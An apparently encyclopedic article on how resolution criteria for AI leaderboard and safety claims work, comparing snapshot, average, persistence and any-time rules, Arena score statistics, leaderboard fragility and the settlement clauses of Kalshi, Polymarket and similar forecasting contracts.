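# Point-in-time snapshots as resolution criteria for AI capability and safety claims

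## What a snapshot criterion is and what the alternatives are

A resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a claim, forecast or commitment came true. Many criteria for claims about artificial intelligence are snapshot rules, which settle the matter with a single reading of a figure on a web page at a set time. A snapshot rule is easy to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it leaves out everything that happened before and after the reading.

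Take the claim that company X has the best AI model at the end of the month. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree on whether it came true. One has in mind the chatbot that users like most, the other the model with the highest marks in mathematics. One stops the clock at noon in New York, the other at midnight in London. In FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a forecasting company, the example is whether Waymo, the robotaxi firm, will expand to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they come months apart. A common check for such looseness, which appears in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, is Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test: could a genuine clairvoyant, handed the question, give a definite answer? (Metaculus is a forecasting website, and Tetlock is a psychologist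 who studies forecasting.)

The claim about company X passes only once its author has fixed five things.

- The resolution source, which is the page, dataset or body whose reading the criterion relies on. A common choice for AI models is Arena, a website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) that ranks chatbots by users' votes.
- The quantity on that source. On 22 November 2026 the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 7 points ahead of the second model. In the software and IT services category, Arena showed a lead of 1 point on the same day.
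- The check time, down to the minute and the time zone. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract uses 10:00 AM US Eastern time, and Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* uses noon. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.
- The tie-break, for two models that share first place.
- The fallback, for a source that is offline at the check time or has closed for good.

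The quantity in a criterion often needs a more careful definition than it seems to. For example, "ranked first" has two meanings on Arena, which gives each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the uncertainty in the scores allows. The best position in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval (the range of plausible values for a score) lies above its own. Several models can therefore have first place within their spread while only one has a raw rank of 1, so whether company X leads or ties depends on which column the criterion uses.

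Sources also change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from a new kind of session on 12 May 2026 and planned to spend the following month adding earlier votes of that kind, going back to March. Scores could shift slightly even if no model changed. A well-specified criterion therefore also states whether later corrections count. Kalshi's rules exclude any that come after the contract expires.

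### Benchmarks, leaderboards, versions and the Arena score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their results on benchmarks or, in Arena's case, by votes. Two scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites research in which small formatting changes, such as reordering the answer choices or adjusting the whitespace, moved a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

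A model version is the specific release, with specific settings, that somebody tested. Companies release several versions under one name. A worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open ranking software, scores three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124, 1098 and 1075 on the same set of votes. The May preview scored below the March version, although their confidence intervals just overlap. A claim about "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could refer to any of the three.

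The Arena score comes from a simple procedure, which Arena's *FAQ* describes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names, and only votes from before that point count. From these votes Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns paired comparisons into ratings. Each AI model gets one number for its strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is

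P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)),

where a and b are the two scores. RTS Arena, a site that rates language models on strategy games with this formula, gives two reference points: a lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. The gaps at the top of the Arena table are far smaller. A 7-point lead works out at 51.0%, so users would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to the runner-up in about 51 votes out of 100. A 1-point lead gives 50.1%. (In a post on extensions of the method, Arena describes its published scores as the fitted strengths times 400, plus 1,000. Taken literally, that puts e in place of 10 in the formula, and 7 points are then worth only 50.4%.)

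Voters respond to presentation as well as content, so Arena offers style control, a statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting. Li and colleagues added variables for length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression, so that the estimates of model strength no longer include the effects of style. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The adjustment is imperfect, since longer answers may also be better. A criterion that cites "the Arena score" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether style control is on.

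Arena computes the score from accumulated votes, so a reading at noon on the 31st does not measure how well a model did that day.

### Five time rules

A criterion's time rule specifies which moment or period counts. In what follows, s(t) is a model's score on day t, T is the last day of the period, and c is the level the claim requires.

- Under a snapshot rule, only the value at one check time counts. With the check on the last day, the claim is true if s(T) ≥ c.
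- Under an any-time rule, the claim is true if the condition holds at any moment before a deadline, that is, if s(t) ≥ c on at least one day.
- Under a persistence rule, the condition must hold without a break for a stated length of time: s(t) ≥ c on k days in a row.
- Under an average rule, the mean over a stated window counts: (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)) / T ≥ c.
- Under a random-time rule, one reading counts, on a day r that a lottery picks and nobody knows in advance: s(r) ≥ c.

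For a claim that one model is ahead of another, the first model's lead replaces s(t) and must be greater than zero.

Question writers often use both snapshot and any-time rules. Metaculus offers a snapshot template for the value of something on 1 January 2040 and an any-time template for whether something happens before that date. Kalshi has used both rules for the same leaderboard. Besides the snapshot contract, it has *TOPAI*, which pays if a company holds first place alone at any daily check before the deadline.

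The rules can give different winners from the same numbers. Suppose two models have these scores over a week.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1500 | 1501 | 1500 | 1499 | 1500 | 1501 | 1498 |
| Model B | 1496 | 1497 | 1502 | 1496 | 1497 | 1498 | 1499 |
| A's lead | 4 | 4 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

B wins by one point if the criterion is a snapshot on day 7. A wins on average score, 1499.9 to 1497.9. A also wins under a three-day persistence rule, because it leads on days 4, 5 and 6, while B never leads two days in a row. Both models satisfy the any-time rule, A on day 1 and B on day 3. If the snapshot day is chosen at random, A wins with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

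The result also depends on the exact terms of each rule. Neither model qualifies under the persistence rule if it requires four days in a row, or if the three days have to be the last three. The any-time rule produces two winners here, which is harmless for a claim that something happened at least once but awkward for a contest. The average rule takes into account how far a model leads, while the random-time rule depends only on how many days it leads. If B had scored 1520 on day 3 instead of 1502, B would have won on the weekly average, but A's chance under the random-time rule would have stayed at 5/7. A random-time rule still rests on one reading, which B wins two times in seven, but nobody can prepare for the moment it is taken.

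Traders in financial options face the same choices. A European option's payoff depends on the price on one date, and an Asian option's depends on the average price over a period. Some barrier options take effect once the price reaches a set level, similar to an any-time rule.

### Three kinds of claim

The time rule matters for evaluation results, forecasts and safety commitments, though people treat it differently in each.

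An evaluation result, such as a benchmark score or a pass in pre-release safety testing, is a statement about how a model did on a test. It often has a date but rarely a period for which it is supposed to hold. Gilda and Gilda complain that leaderboards print scores from 2023 next to new ones without qualification.

A forecast needs an explicit time rule, because sooner or later somebody has to score it or pay it out.

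A safety commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, for example to assess every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such a promise can run for years, which makes it closer to a persistence rule, but outsiders often judge it by what they can see on one date.

The categories overlap. For example, one of FutureSearch's model questions is whether Anthropic will make a formal public determination equivalent to ASL-4, a level on the company's scale of safety precautions, by May 2027. This is a forecast about a safety decision, and it resolves under an any-time rule.

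### Wrong at the moment, or right and misread

A reading can be wrong even when it is taken. While building software to compare AI agents, Gilda and Gilda found that a mismatch between two parts of the program had caused every script failure to be recorded as a success. Their ordinary tests missed the fault, and they discovered it only when they searched the database. Arena reported a milder case on 12 October 2026, when it introduced new rules for deciding whether an AI agent had made a mistake with a command. The old rules had sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures. Anyone who had accurately copied the score the day before still had a faulty figure. Chance also distorts scores when there are few votes or test questions.

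A reading can also be accurate when it is taken but mislead people who apply it to a longer period. In the seven-day example, B is ahead on day 7, but it would be a mistake to conclude that B was the better model that week or will be next week. More votes on day 7 would make the reading more precise but would not correct this mistake. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes the same problem for AI systems in use, where a claim made at release can become outdated because the system's tools, data or surroundings have changed, even if the system never failed a release test.

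*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a small test in which two AI tools classified the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Coteach fell from 75% correct to 50%. Gemini scored 58% both times, even though it got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right and three right that it had previously got wrong. Coteach's drop is a net loss of only three correct answers, which could be due to chance, and the researchers could not tell whether its maker had updated the underlying model.

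In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-source models on 12 collections of dated material, including patents and medical abstracts. They used each model's score on one year's material to predict its score on a later year's, and the errors grew steadily as the gap widened. The models stayed the same while the test material changed. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was twelve months old rather than one. Gilda and Gilda would handle ageing scores by giving each one an expiry date, perhaps weeks away for crowd ratings and months for a controlled human study, though they leave testing these windows to future work.

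A longer window is not always better, because an average that goes back too far includes old performance in a claim about the present. When Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's score, using only the most recent year gave an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all earlier years. This result does not justify checking a leaderboard once at noon, since a year of test items provides far more evidence than a single check.

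## How often chance decides a single reading

A leaderboard score is an estimate from a limited number of votes or test questions, so it usually lies somewhat above or below the value that an unlimited number would give. This difference is the sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, a model with accuracy p on N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For 80% on 500 questions, that is 1.8 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many questions. Scores based on votes also become more precise as the number of votes grows. On 18 November 2026, Arena gave a margin of error of ±7 points for a model with 15,792 votes and ±4 for one with 64,350.

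Benchmark scores also vary because language models usually pick their words partly at random. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs combined, always because three closely matched models had changed places. Repeating a test averages out this variation but does not make up for a small set of questions.

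Agents' results may vary more, because agents work through a task in many steps and one unlucky early step can spoil the rest. The steps of a single task are also not separate pieces of evidence. The test closest to agent work that Gao and colleagues ran was ACEBench, which measures how well models use software tools over several turns. Gemma-4-E4B-it and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest averages, but even 20 runs did not establish which was better.

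### The chance of naming the wrong leader

Suppose that model A is truly better than model B by d points, and that the measured gap between them has a standard error of s. With enough votes, the measured gap follows a normal distribution centred on d. A snapshot names B as the leader if the measured gap falls below zero, which happens when the error in B's favour is larger than d. The probability is

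P(wrong leader) = Φ(−d / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a gap of 5 points and a standard error of 6, this is Φ(−0.83), or about 20%.

A standard error of 6 points for the gap between two models is realistic for Arena. Models with around 10,000 votes have margins of about ±8 points. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 4.1, and if the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(4.1² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.8. On a benchmark, all models answer the same questions, and a question that is easy for one tends to be easy for the others. Part of the error cancels out when their scores are compared, so the gap can be more certain than the separate scores suggest.

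The chance that a single reading shows the wrong leader depends only on the ratio of the gap to its standard error. It is 31% for a gap of half a standard error, 16% for a gap of one, and 2% for a gap of two. The chance rises with more rivals. If A is 5 points better than each of three equally good rivals, and every score has the same independent error as before, at least one rival is ahead of A in 39% of readings.

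The measured gap between two models gives a rough estimate of the true gap. On 18 November, the top two models in the version of the text leaderboard that excludes tied votes were both Google's, at 1550 ± 13 and 1547 ± 7. If the true gap were also 3 points, a new reading with the same precision would put the two in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

### Why a longer window may not help

Averaging several readings is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on how far the readings share the same errors. If n readings have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is the variance of one reading multiplied by

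(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The table applies this to the 5-point gap with a standard error of 6.

| Readings averaged | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 30 | 0 | 1.1 | less than 0.001% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 19% |

Averaging thirty readings makes the error negligible if they are independent, but barely reduces it if their correlation is 0.9. Even an unlimited number of readings with that correlation would not bring the error below 19%, because the variance of the average never falls below the correlation times the variance of a single reading.

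Daily Arena scores are highly correlated because today's score includes yesterday's votes. If votes arrive at a steady rate and count equally, the correlation between the scores after s and t days of voting is √(s/t). For days 81 and 100, it is 0.9.

In fact, an average can do slightly worse than a snapshot here. The formula above assumes that all readings are equally precise, but the last reading of an accumulating score has the most votes behind it. Suppose voting has run for 100 days and the standard error of the gap on day 100 is 6. The mean of the last thirty daily gaps then has a standard error of 6.3 and gives the wrong leader 21% of the time, against 20% for day 100 alone. (This assumes that neither model changes. An average may still be useful for other reasons, such as making a brief push on the score less effective.)

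A window therefore reduces noise only if it brings in fresh data, such as new test runs or votes that the other readings do not include. A leaderboard can also drop old data, as Arena did in July 2026 when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes a more general option, an online score that shifts a little with every new vote. Unlike the ordinary score, it adapts when the mix of votes changes, but it never settles on a final value.

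The any-time rule has the opposite problem, because it gives a weaker model more chances to be lucky. If B has a 20% chance of leading in each of four independent weekly readings, the chance that it leads at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Correlation between the readings helps here, lowering the chance to about 30% at r = 0.9, because B tends to be lucky or unlucky in all four weeks.

A persistence rule almost rules out a false winner. If the weekly readings are independent, B would lead in all four weeks only 0.16% of the time. But A would lead in all four only 41% of the time, so most months would have no winner. A random-time rule leaves the chance of error at 20% because it still relies on one reading.

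### From tied ranks to rank spreads

Arena used to give models tied ranks when their confidence intervals overlapped, so the number of ties depended partly on how it calculated those intervals. In July 2025 it began to give rarer match-ups more weight, which widened the intervals and produced more ties among the same models.

On 14 November 2025 Arena announced that it would replace the tied ranks with the raw rank and rank spread. Arena said that it made the change after suggestions from users, and that the new system is easier to interpret and reflects statistical uncertainty more accurately. The scores and confidence intervals stayed the same. The worst position in a model's spread is one plus the number of other models whose upper confidence limit is above its lower confidence limit.

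On 18 November, three models had rank spreads that included first place. The two Google models both had a spread of 1–3, and a Meta model had a spread of 1–7, although its score of 1533 ± 8 was 17 points behind the leader's.

The rank spread is a cautious measure. The intervals of the Meta model and the leader overlap unless the gap exceeds 13 + 8 = 21 points. But if the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap itself is only √(13² + 8²), or about 15 points. A direct comparison would therefore put the Meta model behind the leader, though it could not separate the two Google models. (Somebody who makes many such comparisons needs a stricter test, because some gaps will look large by chance.)

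Arena uses an even looser definition, under which two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The leader's spread was 1–3 and the fourth model's was 3–11. Both include position 3, so the two models are tied by this definition even though their confidence intervals do not overlap.

### How few votes can change the leader

When the top two models are very close, a few votes can decide their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect and then recalculated the scores in full. In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead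 of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added votes and to votes with the outcome reversed. The table compares how many votes each team needed to change the leader.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
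|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both teams choose the votes by approximation, so their figures differ, by a factor of ten for WebDev Arena. Each team showed that its number of votes is enough, but a smaller set might also work. MT-bench was by far the most stable of the four, at 2.7% of its votes. Huang and colleagues think this may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

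In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry score because each vote's pull is the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told The Decoder (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*) that such voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

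These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would not necessarily change the leader. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. The result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the top two models were almost level, so a snapshot of which one led is little better than a coin toss. But sites do remove votes on a much larger scale. A filter for repeated prompts that Arena strengthened in July 2025 removes around 10% of all votes. In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently and reported only minimal changes in the rankings, but it warned of larger swings where there are few votes. This kind of maintenance could reverse a very small lead, as could deliberate manipulation.

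Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the challenger's whole confidence interval had to be above the other model's. Meeting it took about 13 times as many vote changes on average. A claim that requires a clear lead is therefore much harder to overturn with a few votes than a claim about raw rank, although changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough in several datasets.

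### Why daily checks produce false leads

The guarantee on a confidence interval usually covers only one planned check. If two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level will wrongly indicate that one is better at most one time in twenty. Each further check adds another chance of error. Stopping as soon as the result looks decisive makes this worse, because people then tend to stop when chance has produced a large gap.

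In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way, about as many times as a daily check would in six and a half months. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test. With one planned check, the same methods made a false claim in only 3.3% to 3.6% of them.

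Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of ever making a false claim below a fixed level, however many times the results are checked. They use e-processes, which measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

1. For each pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that A is better than B. On each question the gambler stakes a fixed fraction λ of the money. The new amount is the old amount multiplied by 1 + λZ, where Z is A's score on the question minus B's. With λ = 0.25, the money grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same.
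2. If A is not better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. Since the best stake depends on the unknown gap, the method averages over five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%.
3. The method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight, so longer leaderboards need a shortcut.
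4. Each ordering denies certain claims, such as "A is better than B". The method averages the winnings on all the claims that an ordering denies and discards the ordering for good once this average reaches 20.
5. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on.

There is at least a 95% chance that the true ordering is never ruled out, and as long as it isn't, every reported claim is correct. On a benchmark of fixed size, the questions must come in random order, and the gamblers' odds also account for the questions that remain. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 checks, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of cases.

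Gao and colleagues use e-processes for repeated runs of a whole benchmark, so their method deals with the run-to-run variation described earlier. They divide the benchmark into blocks and put questions that may affect one another, such as the turns of a conversation, in the same block. The stake on each block is proportional to its share of the questions. Otherwise, if A and B were equal overall but each was better on some blocks, A's strong blocks could build up evidence for a lead that does not exist. The method also subtracts a penalty for results that differ from a prediction based on earlier runs, so a steady lead counts for more than an erratic one.

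To allow for the many comparisons, Gao and colleagues raise the level of evidence that each claim needs. The threshold starts at 20 and increases by the shortfall of every claim still below 20. With ten models in a clear order, 45 false claims would have almost no evidence behind them, so each true claim would need about 20 + 45 × 20 = 920.

Unlike either of these methods, the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed for votes between pairs of chatbots. It also selects which models to compare next, as in a tournament. It does not transfer easily to benchmarks. When Gao and colleagues adapted it to simulated benchmark runs, it produced false claims in 0.6% of cases with independent questions and a constant gap between the models. When the gap varied between questions or the answers depended on one another, the rate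 of false claims was between 39% and 90%.

### What the guarantee costs

The drawback of an anytime-valid ranking is mostly delay. Gao and colleagues simulated ten models, in five pairs of equally good models, answering 100 questions per run. Their method needed about 24 runs on average to establish the top four, and it made no false claims. Ordinary t-tests with a correction for multiple comparisons needed only about 10 runs, but they made a false claim somewhere in the ranking in 25% of the simulations. The t-tests never got the top four wrong, so someone interested only in the top four would have gained nothing from the longer wait. When answers within blocks of five questions depended on one another, the averages rose to 47 runs for Gao and colleagues' method and 24 for the t-tests.

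The delay can be short when the gaps between models are large. On GSM8K, two runs were enough for Gao and colleagues to settle 41 of the 45 pairs among their ten models. Khosravi and Huo tested their method on stored results from 395 models. The method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to establish whether each model was in the top three on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because it could drop most models early.

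Closely matched models take much longer to tell apart. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, Khosravi and Huo could confirm none of the true differences among the twenty best models halfway through the questions, and 82% by the end. If someone plans a single check, conventional methods confirm more differences early on, but by the halfway point the new method was at least as good as the strongest of them on five of six benchmarks.

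The leads at the top of Arena are even smaller. With a 7-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's, a gambler staking the best possible amount would typically need about 15,000 direct votes between the two models to turn one unit into 20, even without correcting for other comparisons. The leader on 18 November had 3,309 votes against all opponents combined.

Khosravi and Huo's method requires a fixed list of models, but public leaderboards add new ones every few days. Gao and colleagues allow for new questions, but they restart the evidence from zero for each version of the benchmark and divide the permitted 5% error among the versions. An anytime-valid ranking leaves the order of two models unresolved until there is enough evidence, so a criterion that uses such a ranking has to specify what happens if the order is still unresolved at the deadline.

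## Forecasting questions that read a leaderboard at a set minute

A prediction market has to pay somebody even when the top two models are a point apart, so its contracts need rules that always determine a winner. Most of these rules are tie-breaks and exclusions, and a trader who doesn't read them can judge the models correctly and still lose money.

### One contract, clause by clause

Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* opened on 14 August 2026 with four outcomes: claude-opus-5-max, claude-opus-5-high, claude-opus-4-6-high and "Other". ("Max" and "high" set how much effort a model puts into an answer.) The table compares its rules with those of an August 2025 contract, which had 3,554 traders and about $2 million in trades, according to Polymarket Explorer, a site that displays Polymarket's data.

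| Part of the rule | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible winners | Companies | Three named models and "Other" |
| Check time | Noon, US Eastern time | Noon, US Eastern time |
| Version of the leaderboard | Style control off | Style control off, with a direct link |
| Order | Arena score | Rank, then unrounded Arena score |
| Last tie-break | Company names in alphabetical order | Model names in alphabetical order |
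| AutoEval scores | No rule | Excluded |
| Models that arrive later | No rule | Count as "Other" |
| Site offline at noon | First check after it returns | First check after it returns |
| Site closed for good | Another source | "Other" wins |

The direct link keeps people from reading the wrong version of the leaderboard. In late 2025, visitors saw the version with style control unless they changed the setting. Polymarket ran a separate contract on that version, and the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* call it the default. The two versions can have different leaders. When LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, introduced style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first place on hard prompts.

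Polymarket switched from score to rank in spring 2026. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* puts the score first, while Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* uses the rank. The switch has little effect, because ordering models by rank and then by score gives the same winner as ordering them by score alone. Raw ranks on Arena now follow the scores. Even when Arena gave tied ranks, the model with the highest score was always first or tied for first, because no other model's confidence interval could lie entirely above its own.

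Using the unrounded score makes more of a difference. Arena displays whole numbers, and under the 2025 wording two companies with the same displayed score would probably have counted as tied. Alphabetical order would then have favoured Anthropic over Google, and Google over OpenAI. If two models are equally good and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 6 points, their rounded scores match about 7% of the time. Exact ties between unrounded scores are very unlikely, so alphabetical order now rarely decides the result.

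Both wordings were still in use for June 2026. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* has the old tie-break and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* has the new one, although both pages describe a contract with the same title. If Google had led Anthropic by a fraction of a point, the two wordings could have produced different winners.

### Scores without votes

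AutoEval is Arena's way of scoring a model before people have voted on it. Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which answers people prefer. When a new AI model comes out, Arena has it answer prompts from real users, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models. Arena then combines these predicted votes with the human votes for the other models and calculates a score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

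In a test on more than 40 models, Arena found that AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. The leads at the top of the leaderboard in November 2026 were smaller than that, so without the exclusion clause, AutoEval's prediction of the votes could have settled a contract meant to depend on the votes themselves. Polymarket seems to have added the clause in the second week of August 2026. It is missing from Orrery's *Will qwen3.8-max be the best AI model on August 24, 2026?*, which was already trading on 9 August.

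The exclusion means a new model can be on sale, and even at the top of the table, without being eligible. Arena removes the AutoEval label once a model has enough human votes, so the contract depends partly on when Arena does this. The wait for human votes can be long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives a release date of 28 May 2026 on its page *Claude Opus 4.8*, but Arena did not add that model to its text leaderboard until 6 June, so a snapshot on 31 May would have missed it.

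Polymarket's exclusion does not cover provisional scores that Arena tags as "preliminary". Since September 2025, Arena has put this tag on the scores of models that it tested anonymously before their release, and it keeps the tag on until enough new votes come in.

### New names and missing pages

Polymarket fixes the list of outcomes when a contract opens. Adding a new model midway would take a possible winner away from people who had bought "Other". But any model "not explicitly listed" counts as "Other", and Arena sometimes renames models. In December 2025 it changed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat. In March 2026 it gave an older image model a dated name and reused the original name for the latest version. Read literally, Polymarket's rule could make "Other" the winner if Arena renamed the leading model in the last week. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, the contract follows the renamed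 model.

The rule for a temporary outage gives a definite answer, but it moves the reading to a time that nobody chose. If the site closed permanently, "Other" would win under the August 2026 rules, even if claude-opus-5-max had been first every day until then. The company-level contract for the end of 2026 falls back on "another resolution source", without specifying which. That would probably give a more sensible winner, but traders cannot know in advance which source will decide it.

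### The same leaderboard under other rules

Several companies can win Kalshi's any-time contract, *TOPAI*, if each leads alone on a different day. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a listing for a Kalshi contract of this kind, had OpenAI at 51%, Meta at 28% and xAI at 23%. These add up to 102%, whereas the probabilities in a contest with one winner can total at most 100%.

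"Any time" here means at any 10:00 AM check. This may have mattered in November 2025, when Arena added xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a day later. On 5 December, Google was first on Arena with 1491 points, xAI was second with 1481, and Google's next-highest model had 1451. If the scores were similar in November, xAI led for about a day. Snapshots in the middle and at the end of the month would not have shown this lead, and *TOPAI* would have counted it only if Grok 4.1 was still ahead when Kalshi checked on the morning of the 18th.

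Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, checked the Arena leaderboard at about 5:00 PM Eastern time to resolve *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024). The question opened in December 2024, when OpenAI led with 1366 points, and closed on 14 November 2025 with Google as the winner. The final crowd forecast gave Google a 93% chance. The winner was decided by the column of tied ranks, then by Arena score, then by number of votes. The check happened to fall on the day Arena announced that it would replace the tied ranks, but this could not have changed the result because the highest score wins under either system.

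Polymarket has also tied the check to a model's release instead of a calendar date. A contract on the debut of xAI's next model, reproduced by Polymarket Explorer, uses the model's score at noon on the day after release. If the model has no score by then, the first one to appear counts, but after seven days without a score the contract resolves to "No". A nine-day delay, like the one for Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore lead to a "No" regardless of the score.

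To see how much the terms matter, suppose these are the unrounded scores on 31 December, with style control off. Suppose also that xAI was alone in first place on 12 December but has since dropped back.

| Company | 10:00 AM | Noon | 5:00 PM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1500.4 | 1500.4 | 1500.4 |
| Anthropic | 1499.6 | 1499.6 | 1499.6 |
| OpenAI | Not listed | 1508 (AutoEval) | 1506 (human votes) |

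The contracts would then settle as follows.

| Terms | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025, noon | OpenAI | It has the highest score |
| Polymarket, August 2026, noon | Google | The AutoEval score does not count, and 1500.4 is more than 1499.6 |
| Good Judgment Open, 5:00 PM | OpenAI | It has the highest score |
| Kalshi, *TOPMODEL*, 10:00 AM | Google or Anthropic | Both display 1500, so the number of votes may decide |
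| Kalshi, *TOPAI*, daily at 10:00 AM | xAI, and any other sole leader | It was alone in first place on 12 December |

Two contracts with the same check time have different winners in this example. If Arena had added OpenAI's model an hour after noon, the 2025 wording would have made Anthropic the winner by alphabetical order. The example also assumes everyone uses the leaderboard without style control, although neither *TOPMODEL* nor Good Judgment Open's question specifies the setting.

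### Kalshi's contract on LiveBench

Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* market uses the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark site, at 10:00 AM. It has no tie-break, so if three companies tie for the top score, their "Yes" contracts pay 33 cents each and their "No" contracts pay 67 cents each. This avoids picking a winner by alphabetical order, but a trader who correctly picked a top-scoring company gets only a third of the usual payout.

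As in Kalshi's other contracts, later revisions do not count. If LiveBench found a marking error at 10:05 and the correction reversed the order, the original leader would still win. Traders get a final answer that day, but it may conflict with LiveBench's corrected table. The August 2026 Polymarket contract has no separate clause on later corrections, only the instruction to use the table at the check time.

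In late August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the coding average with 85.99, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Kalshi's year-end contract gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of finishing first, while an eight-member panel gave it 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Abacus.AI, a company Kalshi did not list, had the fifth-place model. If an unlisted company finishes first, which the panel gave a 9.5% chance, all nine of Kalshi's "Yes" contracts pay nothing. Polymarket lets traders bet on such an outcome through its "Other" option.

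### Misreading the page after GPT-5

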